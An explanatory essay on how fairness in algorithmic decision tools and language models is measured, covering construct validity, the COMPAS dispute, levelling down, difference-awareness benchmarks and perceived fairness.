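A bank that wants to check its lending software for fairness can't wait for philosophers or the public to agree on what fairness is. It will probably calculate one of the formal criteria and treat the result as a measurement. We can then ask whether it measures the right thing, as psychologists do with intelligence tests.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies this question to machine learning. It uses the word "construct" for something nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. To measure a construct, people pick something they can observe and assume the two are connected. Many American school districts, for example, rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. Fairness is a construct too, and it is contested because people disagree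 about both what it is and how to measure it.

A good measurement is reliable, meaning it stays about the same when nothing relevant has changed. Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher, scored 6 out of 100 on one of these ratings and 96 the next year, though his teaching can hardly have improved that much. A good measurement also has construct validity, the degree to which it captures the intended concept. A bathroom scale may be reliable, but it isn't a valid measure of height.

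Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity, all of them matters of degree. The table applies them to a court's risk scores.

| Aspect | What to ask | A possible problem with the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A man with no record gets the highest score |
| Content validity | Do they cover the whole concept and nothing else? | They predict arrests, not crimes |
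| Convergent validity | Do they agree with other sound measures? | They agree only with other scores that predict arrests |
| Discriminant validity | Do they pick up something else? | They follow the number of police patrols |
| Predictive validity | Do they predict related facts that nobody used to build them? | They don't predict the crimes people admit to in anonymous surveys |
| Hypothesis validity | Do they fit what researchers know about the subject? | They rise with age, although older people commit fewer crimes |
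| Consequential validity | What happens when people use them? | Police watch high scorers more closely and so arrest more of them |

These questions are about whether the scores measure risk. If they don't, comparing their error rates won't tell us much. Even if they do, we have to ask whether equal error rates measure fairness.

### The choices behind a fairness score

Anyone who calculates a fairness score for the court has to choose which outcome to record, which groups to compare, which metric to use, and how large a gap to tolerate, and none of these choices is purely technical.

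The makers of COMPAS count a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Suppose 40 out of 100 people reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, but the police arrest 30 of them in the first and only 20 in the second. A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity, but it would flag 50% more people in the first neighbourhood than in the second. A tool that predicted crimes perfectly would flag 40 people in each. But an auditor with only the arrest records would calculate false positive rates of 14% (10 out of 70) in the first neighbourhood and 25% (20 out of 80) in the second, and might conclude that the better tool was unfair to the second.

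A similar mistake affected American hospitals that used software to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much patients would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than white patients who were equally ill. Jacobs and Wallach report that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were black. Comparing how accurately the model predicted costs could have failed to reveal this problem, because the error was in treating cost as need.

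The choice of groups matters because a tool can have equal error rates for black and white people, and for men and women, but a different error rate for black women. Auditors also need to know who belongs to which group. Jacobs and Wallach would rather ask people than guess their race from other data, since wrong guesses can also do harm. But Dolata and colleagues point out that laws against collecting sensitive data can stop organisations from checking for the discrimination that the laws are supposed to prevent.

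Jacobs and Wallach argue that ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about what fairness is, not about how to measure it. ProPublica and Northpointe argued in mathematical terms, which made a choice between values hard to follow for the people it affected most. Jacobs and Wallach's argument seems right about that dispute, but some disputes over metrics are about measurement. Hellman and Long both want courts to give equal weight to the harm that mistakes do to each group. They disagree about whether unequal error rates are evidence that a court hasn't done so, and examples such as Hedden's coins can help settle that.

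The size of a gap depends on how we express it. In the court example with base rates of 50% and 20%, the tool wrongly flagged 20% of the people in group 1 who wouldn't reoffend and 5% of those in group 2, so the first rate is four times the second. But the tool correctly cleared 80% and 95% of the same people, and 80 is 84% of 95, so the tool would pass if a court applied the four-fifths rule to these figures.

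### Whether the data show what people are like

In 2016 the computer scientists Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian described two assumptions behind many fairness criteria. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the data closely reflect the qualities that matter for a decision. The second, "we're all equal", is that groups don't differ in those qualities, so any difference between groups in the data must come from bias in how people produced the data.

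Someone who makes the first assumption will conclude that more people reoffend in the first neighbourhood. They will want the tool to give similar predictions to people with similar records, as individual fairness requires. Someone who makes the second assumption will want it to flag equal numbers in both neighbourhoods, as demographic parity requires. The second person is right here, but only because we stipulated that 40 people reoffend in each neighbourhood. A court that had only the arrest records couldn't tell which assumption was right, and would need other evidence, such as surveys of victims.

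Groups can also differ in the relevant quality because of an injustice. If employers discriminate against a group, its members may miss more loan payments. The bank's records are then accurate, but the borrowers can still object that they pay a higher interest rate because employers mistreated them. More accurate data wouldn't resolve that objection, which is about who should bear the cost of the discrimination.

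### What happens outside the software

A fair tool can be part of an unfair decision. Suppose a tool flags 30% of each of two groups, and judges detain everyone it flags in one group but only half of those in the other. The tool satisfies demographic parity, but the court's decisions don't. Andrew Selbst and four colleagues warned in 2019 that computer scientists miss this kind of problem when they consider software apart from the people and institutions around it. They also warned against assuming that fairness means the same thing when a tool is moved to a new setting, and against forgetting that people change their behaviour once they have the tool. They added that the best solution sometimes isn't software.

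Auditors can deal with part of this problem by calculating the same rates for the judges' decisions as for the tool's flags. This would reveal the unequal detention in our example, but not whether the judges had listened to anybody.

Specialists who have to agree on whether a tool is fair may not notice that they mean different things by the word. According to *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019), they use "fairness" for different ideas and, when misunderstood, often fall back on their own field's approach. A lawyer who hears that the tool is fair may think it ignores the traits that the law forbids judges to consider. A statistician may think its error rates are equal across groups, and a sociologist may ask who had the power to introduce it. They could all agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the tool is fair.

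Mulligan and colleagues think this confusion caused some of the argument over COMPAS. They propose a shared set of questions for finding out what each person means, rather than a single correct definition. That should prevent needless arguments, though it won't help people who understand each other but want different things.

### Better scores and worse treatment

The court could make its tool satisfy equalised odds by wrongly flagging 12 more people in group 2. The measured gap in false positive rates would fall from 15 percentage points to zero, but this is levelling down, since nobody would be better off.

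Broome could call the new tool fairer and still tell the court not to use it. But if the court's statisticians report only the gap, they will leave out the reasons against using the tool.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) explains why software designers level down without intending to. A parity criterion requires two groups' rates to match but doesn't specify what the rate should be, so designers usually pick the most accurate model that satisfies it. The way to change a rate with the least loss of accuracy is to change the predictions the model is least sure about, since many of those are wrong anyway. Changing a few of these in each group reduces accuracy less than changing many in one group, so the better-off group gets worse predictions while the worse-off group gets better ones.

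They give the example of cancer screening. Suppose a hospital's model catches 90% of future cancers in white patients and 70% in black patients. The hospital can raise the second figure to 80% by sending more black patients for scans, but it thinks going further would cause too many false alarms. To close the remaining gap, it would have to miss cancers in white patients that it could have caught, which wouldn't help any black patient.

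Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran sample code for two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Each time the code narrowed a gap between men and women, it raised the rate for one sex and lowered it for the other. They also cite a study of image recognition in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by making the software miss more cases in every group.

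A loss to the better-off group is levelling down only if nobody else gains from it. If a firm with ten jobs hires more women, it has to hire fewer men, but the additional women benefit, whereas missing a cancer diagnosis in the better-off group doesn't help anyone else.

Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest setting a minimum rate for each group instead, such as requiring the model to catch at least 85% of cancers in black patients and in white patients. In Feinberg's terms, this standard is noncomparative. The hospital would still have to accept the extra false alarms or pay for a better model, but it couldn't meet the standard by treating anyone worse.

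### Why language models are harder to test

All these metrics assume a tool that makes one kind of decision about one population. A large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, may write a cover letter for one person and explain a blood test to the next. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual criteria either make no sense for such a system or are impossible to apply in practice.

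Fairness through unawareness fails because people reveal their sex, age and origins in almost everything they write. Deleting this information can also make a text harder to understand. Anthis and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose childhood in Portugal makes a trip to South America easy for her. If the mention of Portugal were deleted, readers couldn't guess that Alice had gone to Brazil and spoke the language.

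To compare rates between groups, we need to know who is in each group and what counts as a favourable decision. For a bail tool, we can count the defendants in one county and how many of them the tool flags. For a chatbot, we would have to decide whose conversations to count, and a request for a poem has no obvious equivalent of a flag. Individual fairness would require a measure of similarity that works for both poems and tax returns, and counterfactual fairness would require a causal model of every situation users ask about.

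Removing a model's knowledge of sex could make it judge loan applications more fairly but give dangerous advice about medicines in pregnancy. A company also can't guarantee fairness by combining models that are each fair. Suppose one model screens CVs, another marks a test, and applicants must pass both to get an interview. Each model passes half of the men and half of the women. If the same men pass both but no woman does, half of the men will get an interview and none of the women will.

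Parity can also be worthless when it holds. Fairness might require a search engine to send similar numbers of visitors to equally relevant websites. A chatbot that takes its answer from those websites and sends none of them any visitors would meet that requirement, because every website gets the same number, zero.

The paper's title overstates its argument, which counts against certifying a general-purpose model as fair for every use. A hospital that uses a language model only to decide which patients to see first can compare the model's mistakes across groups, as it could with any other classifier. Anthis and colleagues accept that tests for a particular use are worthwhile, and they want developers to publish information on how people use their models.

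### When fairness requires noticing differences

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. But treating everyone the same can break the law. American employers must make reasonable allowances for religion, so a shop that bans its staff from wearing anything on their heads may refuse a baseball cap but not a hijab.

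Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions to test whether models recognise such cases. In half of each set, the right answer is to treat two groups differently, and in the other half it is to treat them alike. Four sets are about facts, such as which religious groups could reasonably claim asylum. The other four are about values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

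The difference awareness score is the share of questions calling for different treatment on which the model picks the right group. The contextual awareness score is the number of these correct picks divided by the sum of correct picks and cases where the model picks a group when it should treat both alike. Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for different treatment, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the questions that call for equal treatment. Its difference awareness is 60%, and its contextual awareness is 600 ÷ (600 + 200), or 75%. Guessing at random would give about 33% on both.

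Two of the ten models tested, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, scored 95% or more on older fairness tests but seldom reached 75% on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased lowered its difference awareness in nearly every case, even on questions of fact. For instance, a model might correctly answer that women are overrepresented in an occupation but, after being told to be unbiased, answer that neither sex is.

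The questions about values are less convincing as a test. In one, the correct answer is that there should be a greater effort to recruit black Americans as management analysts. A person who opposes affirmative action would get this wrong because they disagree with the test's designers, not because they failed to notice anything. Wang and colleagues recognise this and advise people to choose the sets that fit their own values.

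*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the low scores arise because models can recognise relevant differences but default to the easier option of treating everyone the same. The researchers prompted ten models to decide whether different treatment was justified before answering each question about values. This produced higher difference awareness than any of four other prompting methods in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

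This improvement doesn't prove that the models had better judgement. Different treatment was right for half of the questions in each set, but Llama-3-8B chose it for about 99% or more in all four sets. GPT-5.6 Luna chose it for 97% of the questions on affirmative action and 11% of those on cultural appropriation. A model that nearly always chooses different treatment can get a high difference score, because that score excludes the questions on which equal treatment is right. The prompts may also have encouraged this, since they labelled the two options "liberty" and "difference" after Rawls's two principles. Rawls's difference principle is about helping the worst-off, not noticing differences between groups.

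*DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same Llama model could identify when a correct answer depended on real differences between groups. The model answered yes for 89% of the questions, although yes was correct for 50%. It therefore doesn't seem to have a fixed preference for equal treatment, and its answers depend a lot on what it is asked.

Pan and colleagues then trained the model on explanations of the right answers, and its accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. Nearly all of the gain came from questions that called for equal treatment. But the first stage of training made some of the model's explanations worse. When asked whether a Catholic diocese could favour Catholics for a job teaching religion, the trained model correctly said yes, but added that Catholics have a superior understanding of morality. Pan and colleagues had to add further training to reduce such remarks.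 A score that counted only right answers would not have shown this problem, because the unfairness was in how the model's explanation described people.

They looked for these remarks using software that detects toxic language and a second language model as a judge. Language models used as judges also need checking, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) asks whether they meet the standards of validity that Jacobs and Wallach describe.

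Another, simpler problem with these tests is reliability. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same questions in 22 layouts. The layouts differed only in how the answer choices looked and whether the model gave its reasons before or after its answer. Layout typically accounted for 90% of the variation in a model's difference awareness on a question set. That percentage could be high even if the scores changed little, because repeated runs with one layout may be nearly identical. But the models' rankings changed too, and models often moved from one end of the table to the other, much as Tim Clifford's rating did.

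Tang and colleagues prefer to watch how models behave in conversation. They tell one of two copies of a model that it is, for example, a black physician, have the two copies discuss a question, and count how often each gives way to the other. Across 8 million conversations, they found that each model had stable habits that carried over from one set of questions to another.

A model's behaviour can be stable enough to measure reliably without being unfair. If two people disagree about who may wear a war bonnet, a model could reasonably give more weight to the one who is Lakota. Tang and colleagues count different treatment as unfair only when identity isn't relevant to the conversation. Someone still has to decide when it is relevant, and Wang and colleagues found that models were bad at judging this.

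### Measuring the rest of fairness

An auditor can ask applicants whether they feel fairly treated. Colquitt's questions about respect and explanation need little rewording for a bank that uses an algorithm. Other researchers have written questions for particular technologies. In *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025) gave university students in Bangladesh scenarios about ride-sharing, beauty filters, advertisements, educational recommendations and AI assistants. They wanted to know how people notice possible bias and what control they expect to have. They chose Bangladesh because most earlier research was Western.

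How fair people think a system is depends on what they believe it does. An applicant who wrongly believes that a bank considers her religion may call its software unfair, while one who doesn't know that it considers her postcode may call it fair. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) therefore plan to study what people believe about a system as well as how they rate it. They propose that a fair system must both satisfy formal criteria and seem fair to the people it makes decisions about. Their project has no data yet.

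The proposal is risky because it would give public opinion a veto. A pay system that treated the sexes equally might fail the second condition if people judged it as they judged pay in the German survey. Lindermayr and colleagues want people's judgements to be well informed. That would help if people didn't understand how the system works, but the German respondents already knew each employee's job and pay. It would be safer to treat a low rating as a reason to investigate than as proof of unfairness.

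Auditors can check some parts of a procedure without asking anyone's opinion. They could submit a loan application containing a deliberate mistake and see how long the bank takes to correct it, or count how many appeals reach a person with the power to change the decision. These checks directly test whether a procedure follows Leventhal's rules of accuracy and correctability. They are stronger evidence than a borrower's impression that someone listened, because an institution can listen politely after it has already made its decision.

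The law sometimes uses a broader test. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has long told organisations that fairness means using personal data only in ways people would reasonably expect and that don't harm them without justification. Suppose a supermarket sells its customers' shopping records to a life insurer, which raises premiums for people who buy a lot of wine. The insurer's error rates might be the same for every race and both sexes, but most shoppers wouldn't expect their data to be used this way and could reasonably object.

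This test is closer to the dictionary's "right or reasonable" than any parity criterion is, but it depends heavily on what "reasonably" means. If every supermarket sold its records, shoppers would soon expect it, just as Homans found that people come to think they should get what they usually get. The regulator would then have to decide what people are entitled to expect, and couldn't settle that with a survey.

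### What formal metrics do better

Formal metrics are much easier to audit than most of these alternatives. ProPublica's journalists could compare COMPAS scores with public records without knowing the formula behind them, and their critics could check the results and find a mistake in the data. Two auditors who agree on the outcome, the groups and the metric should get the same answer, but they may disagree about what shoppers would reasonably expect.

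Formal metrics are also hard to improve just by treating people more politely. A bank could improve its questionnaire results by sending kinder rejection letters, but this wouldn't change how many reliable borrowers it had turned down. Even the questionnaire results might not improve much. Rasel and colleagues describe a study of five ways to explain an algorithm's decision, in which people's fairness ratings depended more on whether the decision favoured them than on the explanation.

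Comparing groups can also reveal disparities that nobody involved could see. A woman may not know that she earns less than equally qualified men, but her employer's payroll records would show the gap.

Organisations can manipulate metrics in other ways. A bank could compare only the groups with similar error rates, or leave out people who gave up halfway through a long application. It could also level down, closing the gap by making results worse for the better-off group. Auditors can make this harder by choosing the groups themselves and publishing each group's rates rather than just the gap.

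Mittelstadt and colleagues accept parity metrics as a warning that a system may be harming people, but object to using them as the target when choosing a system. Treated as a warning, false positive rates of 20% and 5% would give the court a reason to find out whether the police arrest people in one group more readily, whether the tool uses facts that predict poorly for that group, or whether the groups really differ in risk. The court might need better records in the first case and a better tool in the second. In the third, it would have to decide whether jail is the right response to a flag, and it couldn't settle that with any metric.
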